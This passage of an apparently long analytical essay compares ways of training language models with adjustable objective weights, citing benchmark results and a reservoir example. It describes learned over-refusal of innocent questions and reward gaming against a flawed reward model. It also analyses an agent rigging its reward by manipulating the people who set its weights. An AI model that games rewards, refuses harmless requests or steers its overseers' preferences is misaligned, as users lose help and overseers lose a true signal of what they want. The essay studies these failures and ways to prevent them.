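| Preference-conditioned policy | One | One model | One | Any the network has learned to follow |
| Rewarded Soup | One per objective | An expert per objective | One | Those that averaging happens to produce |
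| MOD | One per objective | An expert per objective | One per objective | Those that mixing happens to produce |
| LambdaMix | One | An adapter per objective | One | Any the blended adapters have learned |
| MATO | None | One model | Two, plus one per objective | Those that prompts can bring out |

Counting one model run per token slightly understates what Rewarded Soup and LambdaMix require when many people use the model at once, because each new setting needs a new blend of parameters. A policy that takes its objective weights from the prompt can serve everyone with the same parameters.

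### When each method pays

Lee and colleagues measured training time for one pair of objectives, harmlessness and helpfulness, with LLaMA-2-7B. Eleven specialists took 101.94 GPU hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), or about 9.3 each. Two experts for Rewarded Soup took 18.53, and MAESTRO took 8.95. MAESTRO therefore needed almost no more training to cover every weight than a single specialist needed for one. Under the retraining rule, the extra training for a set of m policies would be (m − 1)T.

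Karouzos and Aletras count the answers that the model writes during training, along with the adapter parameters to store. These are their figures for Qwen3.5-9B, a model with about 9 billion parameters, and two objectives:

| Method | Training runs | Answers written | Parameters stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 1 | 32,000 | 13.2 million |
| Weights in the prompt | 1 | 32,000 | 6.6 million |
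| Two merged experts | 2 | 64,000 | 13.2 million |
| Routed experts | 3 | 96,000 | 19.9 million |
| Five specialists | 5 | 160,000 | 33.1 million |

The routed experts are their version of a method called HoE, which trains two experts, merges them into a third, and trains a router to choose between the three. The comparison doesn't include elapsed time. Even 33.1 million parameters is under half a percent of the model's size, so with adapters, storage is a weak argument against specialists, and the training runs matter much more.

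MATO needs no training but generates tokens more slowly. Luo and colleagues report that it takes 0.16 seconds per token, compared with 0.05 for a specialist, while training a set of specialists takes 143.77 hours. If the training and generation times refer to the same hardware and the model answers one person at a time, MATO's extra 0.11 seconds per token adds up to the specialists' training time after about 4.7 million tokens, or 9,400 answers of 500 tokens each. Rewards-in-Context (RiC), which trains one model to produce answers with requested reward scores, took 3.4 hours to train, so MATO's time advantage over it lasts for only about 220 answers. MOD was slow in both training and use in these tests, at 131.43 hours and 0.12 seconds per token.

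Specialist models suit a product with a few settings that its makers can name in advance and want to test separately. A conditioned policy suits a service whose users change the weights often. Combining experts suits a team that already has them or expects new objectives, since each new objective needs only one more expert. Steering a frozen model is best for light use, or for objectives that nobody can list beforehand. One of the datasets that Luo and colleagues use contains 107 different preferences, far too many to train an expert for each.

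### How far below a specialist?

The loss from adjustability at weights w is the specialist's weighted score minus the adjustable policy's, both calculated with w. If the specialist is the best policy for w, the loss can't be negative. When an adjustable policy scores higher, the specialist was not the best policy for w, perhaps because it had too little training or a less suitable design.

The comparison also depends on how researchers divide the computing budget. To choose between early commitment and deferral, engineers need to compare the adjustable policy with one specialist trained with the entire budget. If they have already decided to defer, they need to compare it with a set of specialists that share that budget.

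Lee and colleagues nearly make the first comparison, since each specialist took about as long to train as MAESTRO. They report that MAESTRO matched or exceeded the specialists on the harmlessness, helpfulness and humour tasks. But they show the specialists' results only as plotted fronts, not in the tables that score the other methods, so they give no figure for the loss at each weight.

In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) used their method, MOC, to train a single Llama model on eleven weight settings, with the weights in its prompt. Its hypervolume was 14.18 for humour and helpfulness, against 6.77 for specialists, and 10.22 for harmlessness and helpfulness, against 9.05. However, they tested MOC at eleven settings and trained specialists for only five, and extra policies can raise hypervolume without any policy getting better. At the reservoir, policies A, B and C have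 a hypervolume of 36, measured from (0, 0), and adding D raises it to 40. He and colleagues say that training MOC takes about as much computation as ordinary single-objective training, but their main results don't include training hours or match total computation between methods.

He and colleagues also tested MOC on a small control task in which an agent controls a fisherman who can fish or gather wood. One MOC network produced a range of trade-offs close to the Pareto front, while nine specialists trained on weighted sums mostly favoured one objective. They treat this as a weakness of the specialists, but favouring one objective may have been the best policy under those weights. In the reservoir example, every specialist with w above 0.6 should choose A and produce no irrigation.

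MOC also uses its weights differently. It maximises the weighted sum, but it also penalises the network when its average rewards differ from the weights. If we divide the reservoir scores by 10, D scores (0.8, 0.2). A user who sets the weights to 0.8 and 0.2 should get A under a weighted sum, but D has no penalty and might win under MOC. This could suit someone who thinks of the weights as the proportions they want in the results, but it would be a mistake for someone who thinks of them as how much a unit of each reward is worth. A fair comparison would have to score both methods by what the user meant.

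### The closest comparison available

Karouzos and Aletras report a measure that fits the question better than hypervolume. For each setting of the weights, they compute the weighted score of the policy the method produces, then average over the settings. This average is the expected utility if every tested setting is equally likely. The table shows it for two models on three tasks: answering risky questions helpfully but harmlessly, solving maths problems while following formatting instructions, and rewriting comments to hide personal details while keeping the wording. They trained two sets of five specialists with slightly different algorithms, and the last column shows the better set.

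| Task and model | LambdaMix | Weights in the prompt | Averaged experts | Routed experts | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.910 | 0.878 | 0.857 | 0.868 | 0.861 |
| Safety, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.904 | 0.872 | 0.861 | 0.870 | 0.863 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.867 | 0.726 | 0.784 | 0.790 | 0.796 |
| Maths, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.897 | 0.745 | 0.852 | 0.871 | 0.891 |
| Rewriting, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.675 | 0.660 | 0.687 | 0.681 | 0.687 |
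| Rewriting, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.688 | 0.632 | 0.664 | 0.668 | 0.694 |

Each specialist had the same training budget as the whole of LambdaMix. The specialists' averages cover five settings, while the other averages cover eleven. This should slightly favour the specialists, because the extreme settings make up more of their average and the best available scores tend to be highest there.

LambdaMix beat the specialists on safety and maths but did slightly worse on rewriting. Averaging two experts was never more than 0.04 worse than training five specialists. Putting the weights in the prompt did well on safety but lost up to 0.15 on maths. Making the weights adjustable can therefore reduce performance a lot, even when each run has the same training budget.

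LambdaMix's lead over the specialists is hard to interpret because it has two adapters and each specialist has only one. At equal weights on the safety task with Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix averaged 7.04 (5.586 for helpfulness and 8.487 for harmlessness), while the corresponding specialist averaged 6.39. The paper also includes a control that keeps LambdaMix's two adapters and training budget but fixes both the blend and the weights at 0.5, which in effect makes it an equal-weights specialist with LambdaMix's design.

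Karouzos and Aletras report the control's hypervolume (0.8203) and the narrow range of its scores, which together imply that it averages at least 7.16. The adjustable policy therefore scored at least 0.12 lower than a specialist of the same design. The loss is small, but it reverses the ranking. Most of LambdaMix's lead over the ordinary specialists seems to come from its design, and adjustability made it slightly worse. These results cover one task and one model, and the tables give no margins of error, so the difference could be chance.

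LambdaMix didn't always score highest. With Olmo 3 7B, another language model, routed experts beat it on safety (0.848 to 0.830) and maths (0.704 to 0.674). But the experts used three times as many training answers, and the paper doesn't test whether LambdaMix would have matched their scores with the same number.

Luo and colleagues compare MATO with specialists on humour and helpfulness, again as plotted fronts. RiC, MOD and the specialists responded smoothly to changes in the weights, but generally scored lower than the methods that left the model frozen. Luo and colleagues suggest that the test questions differed from the training data. If so, the lower scores reflect how well the training carried over, and we can't use them to measure how much performance is lost by making the weights adjustable. MATO's advantage over describing the preferences in the prompt was modest. When GPT-4o graded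 Qwen3-8B's answers on a five-point scale, MATO averaged 4.30 and plain prompting 4.19. The gap was wider for each user's worst-served preference, 3.42 against 3.23.

### Dials that barely turn

A user who changes the weights expects the answers to change with them. Karouzos and Aletras counted reversals, cases where a small increase in an objective's weight lowers its average score. With eleven settings, and so ten steps, a network unaffected by the objective weights would show about five reversals per objective by chance. On the safety task with Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix had one reversal for helpfulness and none for harmlessness. Putting the weights in the prompt gave three and two. Panacea, which builds the weights into the internal scaling of an adapter, had five and five, and MOC had six and four, so changing the weights had no clear effect with either method.

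In He and colleagues' tests, MOC's results followed the order of the weights perfectly, as the specialists' did. Karouzos and Aletras had adapted MOC to a different training algorithm and trained it on only 32,000 answers, which may explain the difference. A method's success in one set-up is weak evidence that its adjustable weights will work in another.

Prompts show the same sensitivity. The best method in Lee and colleagues' tests was based on prompts, but prompts hardly changed the scores in Karouzos and Aletras's. One likely reason is that Lee and colleagues describe each objective in a sentence, while Karouzos and Aletras use labels such as "pku_helpfulness", each followed by a number. When Lee and colleagues removed their descriptions, the network lost part of its range at the extremes. Lee and colleagues also used a learning rate ten times higher and adapters of eight times the rank,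 a measure of an adapter's capacity.

A front can look uneven even when the network is working properly. On the rewriting task, five of LambdaMix's eleven settings gave identical scores with Qwen3.6-27B because the rewrites were already keeping nearly all the original wording. A front can also be short because the objectives barely conflict. To measure conflict, Lee and colleagues took pairs of answers from a model trained for neither objective and checked how often two reward models preferred the same answer. The reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness agreed 26% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance, so gains on one objective usually came at the other's expense. Those for a summary's quality and its faithfulness to the original, which conflict less, agreed 44% of the time. With a different reward model for quality, MAESTRO gave almost the same summary at every setting, but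 even specialists differed only slightly. Engineers who see a short front can train two or three specialists to find out whether the network or the objectives are responsible.

Extreme weights also cause problems. When an objective has a weight of exactly 0, training doesn't reward improving it, even when doing so wouldn't hurt the others. If irrigation had no weight, a policy worth (10, 0) would tie with one worth (10, 3). A small positive weight breaks the tie. A wide range of results can also be misleading. On the maths task with Qwen3.6-27B, routed experts covered a range of 0.77 in accuracy and LambdaMix covered 0.48, but the extra range was at the low end, where users gave up accuracy for little benefit.

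An adjustable weight that works on average can still fail on a particular question. Karouzos and Aletras asked LambdaMix about manipulation techniques in marketing. As the weight on helpfulness rose from 0 to 0.5 to 1, the helpfulness score rose from 4.7 to 5.7 to 8.0, while the harmlessness score fell from 10.6 to 5.8 and then rose to 7.8. Someone who chose 0.5 as a compromise would therefore get an answer that scored worse on both measures than the answer at 1.

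MATO can override the dial by design. As it writes, it lowers the weight of any objective that is ahead and raises the weight of any that is behind:

new weight on objective k ∝ (user's weight on k) × exp(−Rₖ/τ)

Rₖ is MATO's running estimate of how well the answer serves objective k, and τ controls how freely the weights can move. Luo and colleagues set τ to 1. If a user gives expertise a weight of 0.8 and accessibility 0.2, and the estimate for expertise rises 2 above the estimate for accessibility, the weights become about 0.35 and 0.65. The prompt still contains the original weights, which limits the effect. This correction helps when a model neglects one of several equally weighted objectives, but a user who wanted an answer that strongly favors one objective may not get it.

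### Learning to please a flawed judge

A network that learns from a reward model also learns the reward model's mistakes. Lee and colleagues found that policies with a heavy weight on harmlessness refused to answer innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yoghurt. The reward model used in training scored these refusals highly, but a different harmlessness model penalised them. When the researchers rescored the results on that dataset with new reward models, the half of every method's front that put more weight on harmlessness got worse on both objectives.

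An adjustable policy is especially vulnerable to this kind of error because users can turn the other objectives down. At equal weights, the helpfulness reward still rewards answering a question about yoghurt, but with all the weight on harmlessness, nothing offsets the error. Developers who check only the default setting could miss it.

One useful test is to rescore the same answers with reward models that were not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead in this test, while RiC, which learns to reproduce particular reward scores, fell far behind. Luo and colleagues also report that training can raise a model's scores without improving its answers, and they list avoiding this problem as an advantage of leaving the model frozen. LambdaMix's results on the rewriting task need the same check, because the same evaluator scored the answers in training and in testing.

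Even with a sound reward model, the objectives still need a common scale. LambdaMix divides each score by the spread of that objective's scores across eight answers to the same question. But the spread differs between questions, so the same weights can mean a different trade-off each time. Dividing by the spread raised hypervolume for all four models on safety, for two of four on maths, and for neither of the two tested on rewriting.

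### The training distribution is a partial commitment

Developers training a preference-conditioned policy must choose which objective weights to train it on. They usually draw the weights from a fixed probability distribution and maximise the average weighted score. The choice of distribution matters because a real network has limited capacity and training time, so training it on one setting of the weights leaves less of both for the others. If the network could learn the best policy for every setting, the distribution wouldn't matter as long as it covered them all.

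In the worst case, the network ignores the weights in its input. Lee and colleagues show that it then learns the best single policy for the mean of the training distribution, just as under early commitment. In the reservoir example, that policy would be C if the mean were 0.5 and A if it were 0.7. A network that responds only partly to the weights falls between early commitment and full deferral, so its developers have chosen part of the trade-off, even if they didn't mean to.

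A network that responds to the objective weights can still serve some users poorly. Suppose a change raises the score by one point for 90% of the objective weights used in training and lowers it by one point for the other 10%. The average rises by 0.8, so training will favour the change. But that 10% could represent far more than 10% of the eventual users, since the developers chose the training distribution before they knew who those users would be.

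Lee and colleagues tested three fixed distributions of weights: one that favoured the extremes, one that treated all weights equally, and one that favoured the middle. The one that favoured the middle was the best of the three when the objectives were harmlessness and helpfulness. It was the worst when they were humour and helpfulness, where it left the network with almost no range. Developers couldn't have known this without trying the distributions.

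The commitment can be hard to spot in a training schedule. LambdaMix cycles through four settings: all the weight on one objective, all of it on the other, an even split, and one drawn at random. All four start at an even split and move outwards. After about 40 of the 500 updates, the first two are within 1% of the extremes. The random one also keeps moving, so a setting that began as 0.3 would end near 0.06. A user who asks for 0.3 therefore relies largely on adapters trained at other settings. This worked well on the safety task, where ten of the eleven settings tested with Qwen3.5-9B gave results that no other setting dominated.

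MAESTRO changes the distribution of objective weights during training. It tries a small batch of random weights, shifts the distribution towards those with low scores, and trains on weights drawn from the updated distribution. For harmlessness and helpfulness, its score at the worst-performing weight setting averaged 0.76 over five training runs, compared with 0.41 for the best competing method in the table. For humour and helpfulness, the scores were 1.08 and 0.67. On summaries, where the objectives barely conflicted, MAESTRO did slightly worse than the best competitor.

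This is still a choice about which users to serve. MAESTRO targets low scores, which aren't always signs of poor training. At the reservoir, even a perfect policy scores only 6 when w is 0.5, compared with 9 when w is 0.9. A method that targeted the lowest score would keep training near 0.5 even after it had learned C perfectly, while users at 0.9 might be getting 7 out of a possible 9. MAESTRO ranks answers within each batch before comparing them, which stops one objective's larger numbers from dominating, but it doesn't measure the best score each user could have had. To target the largest shortfall, the developers would need to know the best achievable score at each setting, and the obvious way to find it is to train specialists.

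## When leaving the weights open does harm

Leaving the weights open could make people worse off even if adjustable weights required no extra resources and every setting worked as well as a specialist. The calculations so far have mostly assumed that better information about the weights will come and that the later chooser will use it well. If either assumption fails, a policy that nobody can adjust may be better.

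### Discovering a taste and acquiring one

Suppose the council sets w, the weight on electricity, at 0.1 today and at 0.9 in ten years. The residents may never have had a reliable supply, and find out during a trial season that it matters far more than they had guessed. Or the agent may run A for ten years, so that the farms close, the farmers move away, and the people who stay want electricity.

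An engineer who averages the best later scores, as in Kreps's formula, credits A with 9 points in both cases, though A is worth only 1 by the original weights. The 9 is right if the residents discovered a taste they had all along, because the original weights were then mistaken. But if they acquired the taste because the agent ran A, the original weights weren't mistaken when the council chose them, and A destroyed the farms those weights were meant to protect.

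One test of whether the council discovered a taste or acquired it is whether trying the policies in a different order would eventually have led to the same weights. A discovered taste should pass, while an acquired one may not. The test doesn't settle whose view should count. People are glad of many tastes they have acquired, and engineers who lock in this year's weights impose them on residents who may no longer share them. A fixed policy shapes tastes too, since ten years of B would bring more farmers to the valley. But if a change of mind depends on what the agent did, engineers can't count it as information that waiting revealed. They could at least score each policy by both the old and new weights, and show the council where the scores differ.

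### When a shorter menu is better

A later choice can be worse even if nobody's preferences change. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) describes someone who wants a vegetarian lunch in the morning but knows she will crave a hamburger by lunchtime. She may be better off choosing a restaurant that doesn't serve hamburgers. Kreps's conditions rule out this case because he assumes that adding options to a menu never makes it worse.

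Gul and Pesendorfer assume instead that if she likes menu M at least as much as menu N, then the two menus combined are no better than M and no worse than N. They call this condition Set Betweenness. Together with completeness and transitivity, continuity and independence, it gives the formula

value of menu M = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where x and y each range over the options in M. Here u ranks the options as she would if she could commit to one in advance, and v measures how tempting each one is. She picks the option with the highest u + v. If a more tempting option is on the menu, resisting it has a cost, equal to the difference between the two values of v.

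Suppose the council thinks it over calmly in winter and sets w to 0.5, so u is 6 for C and 5 for A. A becomes tempting in an August heatwave, when everyone wants air conditioning. In the table, v is 0 for C and varies for A.

| Temptation of A | Council's choice from A and C | Value of having both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | 6 |
| 0.5 | C | 5.5 |
| 3 | A | 5 |

A menu with only C is worth 6 in every row. In the middle row the council never runs A, but resisting it lowers the value by half a point, perhaps because of long meetings and angry phone calls.

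Economists since Robert Strotz in the 1950s had explained why people want to commit themselves as a conflict between an earlier self and a later one with different preferences. On that view it's hard to say whether removing an option makes the person better off, because the two selves disagree. Gul and Pesendorfer's diner has the same preferences all day, so she is clearly better off without the hamburger.

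Engineers can have trouble telling whether they are looking at a temptation. The demand for air conditioning in August might instead be evidence that people need cooling more than the council realised in winter, in which case removing A would be a mistake. *Temptation with Uncertain Normative Preferences* (Stovall, 2014) shows that when a person faces temptation and is also unsure what is best, her ranking of menus isn't enough to work out what she thinks is best.

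Stovall also gives what seems to be the best reply to the temptation objection, which is to wait for the information and then commit just before temptation arrives. In his example, a diner doesn't know whether steak or pasta is healthier, and a study will settle the question tomorrow morning. At dinner, she will be tempted by whichever is less healthy. She would rather choose tomorrow between a steak-only restaurant and a pasta-only one than go to a restaurant that serves both. Similarly, the council could set w in spring, once it knows how much snow will melt into the reservoir, and lock it until autumn. This still defers the choice, but the engineers have to build a way to lock w as well as a way to set it.

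It works only if the information comes before the temptation. A heatwave can bring both at once, by showing how much people need cooling and pushing the council to overreact. A partial restriction may then be the best option available, as discussed below.

### People who don't know what they want

The later chooser may know no more than the engineers did, because she has never tried the options. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* models this with four options, each with a fixed probability of paying off that nobody knows at the start. In each of 50 rounds, a simulated person asks for an option and an assistant decides which one to use. Only the person sees whether it paid off.

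The researchers trained one assistant for each kind of learner, and another that assumed the person already knew which option was best and made only occasional mistakes. The table shows how much each assistant changed the total reward, compared with the person acting without an assistant.

| How the person learns | Assistant with the right model | Assistant that assumes she knows |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
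| Repeats an option after a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options she is unsure about, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Learns almost perfectly | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The second learner does badly alone because she drops a good option as soon as it fails once. But she is the easiest to help, since each request shows the assistant whether the last option worked. With help, she fell short of always using the best option by a total of 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best unassisted learner. So a council that decides badly may still be easy to help if it reacts promptly and openly to results.

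The paper also proves that the wrong assumption can do lasting damage. Suppose the assistant always uses the option the person has requested most often, and she has bad luck the first time she tries the best one. She stops asking for it, the assistant never offers it, and the two can settle permanently on a worse option. For example, a council that tried C once, during a drought, might never try it again.

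These results support deferral only where people get to try the policies. In one version, where the assistant could act before the person did, it learned to try all the options evenly at first so that she could compare them, then watch what she picked, and finally stick with her favourite. But a trial can mean spending a season under a worse policy. If w is really 0.9, one season of B scores 1 when A would have scored 9. The council might therefore prefer to run its trials in a simulator, if it can judge the results without living with them.

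All the people in these experiments were simulated with simple rules, and their tastes never changed. The results therefore apply to discovering a taste, and can't show whether an assistant that steers what people try also changes what they like.

### Rigged learning

If engineers score an agent by the weights people give it, the agent may gain by influencing those weights. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that learn a reward function while maximising it. In its example, a child will take up whichever career a parent recommends. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. The mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother carries a penalty of 1. A child who wants the highest reward will ask the mother and get 9, since asking the father gives only 1. But whichever career is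 right, asking the mother is 1 point worse than asking the father.

The reservoir has the same problem. The best available score is 6 when w is 0.5, but 9 when w is 0.1 or 0.9. If the engineers score the agent by whatever weights the council enters, the agent gains 3 points when the council moves from 0.5 to either of those extremes. If the agent could run a publicity campaign that used up 1 point and moved the council from 0.5 to 0.9, its best score would rise from 6 to 8.

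| Plan | Value at w = 0.5 | Value at w = 0.9 | Score the agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run C, no campaign | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Run the campaign, then A | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Run A, no campaign | 5 | 9 | 5 |

The agent does best by running the campaign, even though running A without one would be better at both weights.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if nothing the agent does can change the expected value of the reward function it will learn. The process at the reservoir is riggable because the campaign moves the expected value of w from 0.5 to 0.9. They prove that under an unriggable process, an agent that maximises its expected reward never chooses a plan that is certain to be worse than some other plan under every reward it might learn. Under any riggable process, the agent would choose such a plan for at least one relabelling of the rewards.

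An unriggable process can still do harm. In another of their examples, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss will decide whether it plays white or black. It will be rewarded if its own side wins, but before the toss it can choose to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. Whichever it chooses, it is equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

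A campaign at the reservoir could have a similar effect. Suppose it was equally likely to push the council's weight from 0.5 to 0.9 or to 0.1. The expected weight would still be 0.5, but the best available score would rise from 6 to 9. A survey that revealed a weight of 0.9 or 0.1 would raise the expected score by the same 3 points. The value-of-information formula therefore gives the same value for learning that a council holds an extreme view as for causing it to hold one.

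To exclude this, Armstrong and colleagues define a stronger condition. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the agent's observations are only evidence about those facts:

P(R | history) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | history)

The sum is over the possible environments μ. Under this condition, the agent's actions can affect how much it learns, but not what there is to learn. A standard assistance game meets the condition, because θ is fixed before play begins and the agent can only gather evidence about it. The obvious way to set up a dial, defining the right weights as whatever the council enters in June, doesn't meet it, because the agent's actions could affect what the council enters.

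Training can avoid the problem even when the weights are adjustable. MAESTRO and LambdaMix, for instance, fix the weights before the model writes an answer, so the model can't increase its reward by using the answer to change them. The danger comes from training an agent over long periods in which people adjust the weights in response to what it does.

Armstrong and colleagues also propose a counterfactual rule, under which the agent would aim for the weights that the council would have entered if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent could still run a campaign, but it would learn nothing from the result about what the council would otherwise have said. They tested the rule in a small gridworld where the agent could ask a parent which career to pursue or go straight for either money or a stethoscope, and they treated the mother's answer as correct. When each parent was equally likely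 to name either career, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer, and its reward averaged 2.45 by the mother's standard. The counterfactual agent averaged 5.0. In another test, both parents would have said "doctor". The ordinary agent avoided asking and went straight for the money, earning a true reward of −0.1, while the counterfactual agent earned 0.9.

The rule makes the agent disregard anything the council learns from watching it work, which removes one of the main reasons to wait. It would also stop an assistant from helping people discover their tastes, since that involves influencing what they ask for. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable", and that the alternative requires settling a lot in advance. Designers who want the council to keep learning probably have to accept some risk of rigging.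 They can reduce it by having someone other than the agent present the results and by keeping the agent out of the debate about the weights.

Fixing the weights doesn't prevent every kind of manipulation. If the engineers measure irrigation by how few farmers complain, the agent can raise its score by making it harder to complain, no matter who sets w.

### When other people need to know

Keeping options open can also be a mistake because of how other people respond. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by visibly giving up the freedom to back down, since the other side then has to adjust. The same reasoning applies when people need to rely on a promise.

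Suppose farmers will plant in spring only if they can count on summer water. As before, w is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, and the council will announce it in June. If the engineers publicly commit to C in March, the farmers plant and C scores 6. If the engineers leave the choice open, the farmers leave their fields bare and irrigation is worth nothing. The council then does best with A whatever w is, which scores 9 or 1, averaging 5. Waiting therefore loses 1 point compared with committing to C, whereas it gained 3 when the farmers planted regardless. Good's theorem doesn't apply here because waiting changes what each act leads to.

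Leaving the choice open also invites pressure on whoever makes it. If a power company gains 4 points whenever the council picks A over C, it has a reason to spend up to 4 points on lobbying each time the choice comes up.

A commitment helps in these cases only if other people see it and believe it before they act. Nobody would decide to plant if the engineers had fixed the weights in private, or if everyone knew the engineers could change them by retraining over a weekend. An irreversible commitment also works badly if circumstances change.

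The engineers may need to commit only to the part that others depend on. If they guarantee at least 6 units of irrigation, the farmers will plant, and the council can still choose between B and C in June. It will pick B when w is 0.1 and C when w is 0.9, for an average of 7.5, which is better than committing to C or leaving everything open.

### The wrong hand on the dial

Anyone who gains control of an adjustable agent can change its priorities. Suppose the reservoir's engineers add flood safety as a third objective and train a preference-conditioned policy on every combination of weights, including those with zero weight on safety. They have then trained the agent to run the dam as though floods didn't matter. A careless manager who wants more electricity, or an intruder, can get that behaviour by changing one number.

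With a fixed policy, the same person would have to retrain the agent or find another way around it. How much protection this gives depends on the person. Lee and colleagues trained an adapter in only about nine hours on one graphics processor, so having to retrain wouldn't deter a skilled attacker who had a copy of the model. But it would stop most careless managers, and a retraining run is harder to hide than a changed setting.

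The risk is easy to compare with the benefits if both are in the same units. Suppose leaving the safety weight open gains 3 points a season because the council can respond to new information, while a flood caused by misuse would lose 1,000. Then the engineers should fix the safety weight if leaving it open raises the chance of such a flood by more than 0.3 percentage points a season. Few designers could confidently estimate a probability that small, which is a good reason to fix the weights whose misuse would do the most damage.

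A password or a limit in the control software helps against managers and most intruders, but the unsafe behaviour remains in the network, available to anyone who gets past the software. Leaving very low safety weights out of training gives some extra protection, although the network may still respond to them.

### What's missing from the menu, and what there is too much of

No choice of weights can help with an objective that the engineers left out. C, worth (6, 6), dominates a policy worth (5, 5), so a training algorithm can discard the second policy. Suppose that policy keeps enough water in the river for fish and scores 9 on a fish objective that nobody listed, while C scores 1. With equal weights on all three objectives, the discarded policy would score 6.3 and C would score 4.3. But if the algorithm has discarded it, the council cannot recover it with any value of w from 0 to 1.

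Committing early leaves the same gap, so the gap isn't a reason to fix the weights. But a dial adds the danger of looking complete. If the engineers tell the council that their set contains the best policy for every trade-off, they are right about electricity and irrigation, but the council may think they mean every trade-off it cares about. Waiting can also make the omission easier to repair, particularly if the engineers have stored a model of the dam that includes the conditions fish need. For this, the council must be able to reject every policy on offer, and the engineers must treat a rejection as a sign that something is missing.

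Adding policies can also make the choice worse. Suppose the council knows that C scores exactly 6. It also has estimates for some unfamiliar policies. Each of these would actually score 5, but the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. With one unfamiliar policy, the estimate will be above 6 about 16% of the time. With ten, if their errors are independent, at least one estimate will be above 6 about 82% of the time. A council that always picks the policy with the highest estimate therefore loses about 0.16 points on average with one unfamiliar policy and 0.82 with ten.

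A council that understood this would trust C more than a policy with a slightly higher but uncertain estimate. Thorough testing also reduces the errors, but each policy takes effort to test. A shortlist of five well-tested policies may therefore serve the council better than a dial with a thousand settings.

Temptation may also get worse with more options. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptations might add up, and that a combined menu could then be worse than either of its parts, which would violate Set Betweenness. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argue in *Temptation Driven Preferences* that Set Betweenness rules out plausible kinds of temptation.

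### Leaving part of the choice open

Most of these objections apply to some settings of the weights and not to others, so the engineers can often keep most of the benefit of waiting by restricting the choice. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2005), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study restrictions of this kind for someone deciding how much to save. She will learn later how much she needs to spend now, and nobody else can observe this. When the time comes, though, she will also want to spend more than she currently thinks is right. Her present self values spending c now and keeping k for later at

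θU(c) + W(k)

where θ is her need to spend. Her later self multiplies W(k) by some β below 1, so she gives the future too little weight.

Amador and colleagues conclude that the best restriction always gives everyone above a certain level of need the same amount to spend, as a minimum savings requirement does. If left free, someone with the greatest possible need would spend more than even that need justifies. No news could justify that extra spending, so ruling it out loses nothing. At lower levels of need, high spending could be a response to real news, so there is reason to allow it.

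As a simple example, suppose the right value of w for the reservoir will turn out to be 0.1 or 0.5, with equal chance, and only the council will know which. The council also exaggerates the case for electricity, acting as if w were 0.2 higher than the right value. The scores in the table use the right value.

| Policies available | Choice if w is 0.1 | Choice if w is 0.5 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
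| A, B and C | B, scoring 9 | A, scoring 5 | 7 |
| B and C | B, scoring 9 | C, scoring 6 | 7.5 |
| B | B, scoring 9 | B, scoring 5 | 7 |
| C | C, scoring 6 | C, scoring 6 | 6 |

Removing A beats both leaving everything open and committing to any one policy, because A is never the right choice here. If w might also be 0.9, removing A would lose 3 points in that case, and would be worthwhile only if the chance of that was below one in seven.

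The engineers could impose this restriction by limiting w to values below 0.6 or by requiring a minimum amount of irrigation. These aren't equivalent in general, because giving irrigation a minimum weight doesn't guarantee a minimum amount of water. At w = 0.61, for example, irrigation has 39% of the weight, but the agent still runs A, which provides none. People who need to be sure of some water should therefore ask for a minimum amount of it.

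It is better to settle minimum amounts before training. If the council insists on some irrigation in every run, it may need D, and engineers who trained only A, B and C couldn't offer it. The engineers also need a rule for years with too little water to meet the minimum, because a set of requirements can be impossible to satisfy, while a weighted sum always has a best policy.

AI companies already restrict choices in this way. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, combines root-level rules with defaults that users or developers can override. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the hard rules are mostly prohibitions, such as those against contributing to catastrophic risks or direct physical harm, and are meant to be few because they limit what people can do with the models. The model should refuse to help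 a user make a bomb, but a user's request for a humorous insult should generally override the default against abuse.

A model can adjust its tone to fit the conversation without being told to, but it should depart from defaults such as truthfulness only when explicitly instructed. OpenAI wants changes to these defaults to be visible and says they "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". The same precaution is sensible against rigging and acquired tastes, because a weight that a system infers from people's behaviour can change without anyone deciding to change it.

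The *Model Spec* ranks instructions by authority and doesn't assign numerical weights, so a lower-ranking request can't override a hard rule, however strongly someone makes it. This ranking is closer to the ordered goals that Shakerinava and colleagues study than to a weighted sum. The document describes target behavior, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully follow it, so a trained model may still violate a priority that the document fixes.

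Someone also has to be able to change the fixed part, or the engineers have committed early on those objectives after all. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the *Model Spec*, and a broad group from across the company approves the final version. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, points out that whoever is at the platform level can change the other rules. The hard rules therefore bind users and developers but not OpenAI, which can still change them later with few outside checks.

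Requiring several people to agree reduces the risk of misuse but blocks some good changes. Suppose each of two officials has a 5% chance of approving a harmful change and a 90% chance of approving a good one, independently of the other. If both have to agree, harmful changes pass 0.25% of the time and good ones 81% of the time. That trade-off is good for a flood-safety weight but probably poor for a weight the council needs to adjust every week. The officials may also not be independent, for instance if they answer to the same manager.

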